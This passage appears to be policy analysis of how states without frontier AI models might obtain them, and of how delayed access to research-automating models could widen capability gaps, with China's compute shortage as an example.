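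A state without such models gains from automation only if it can obtain them. It could rent access, but the American government can cut that off, as its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed. It could also steal the weights or wait for another developer to release a similar model openly. Copying the methods may be valuable too. Anthropic withheld much of METR's most informative evidence because publishing it might speed up other developers.

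A delay in getting these models can widen the capability gap. Suppose a state project is seven months behind the leader, and each doubles its research speed when its models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and, over the next seven months, makes progress that would have taken 14 months at the old speed, while the state project makes seven months' worth. By the time the state project speeds up too, the capability gap has doubled, although the project is still seven months behind in time.

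Even that assumes the state project has enough chips to run its automated researchers and their experiments. A rich state with plenty of chips and few experts would gain the most from obtaining such models. China has many experts but about a seventh of America's computing power, so automation could make its chip shortage matter more and its experts less of an advantage.
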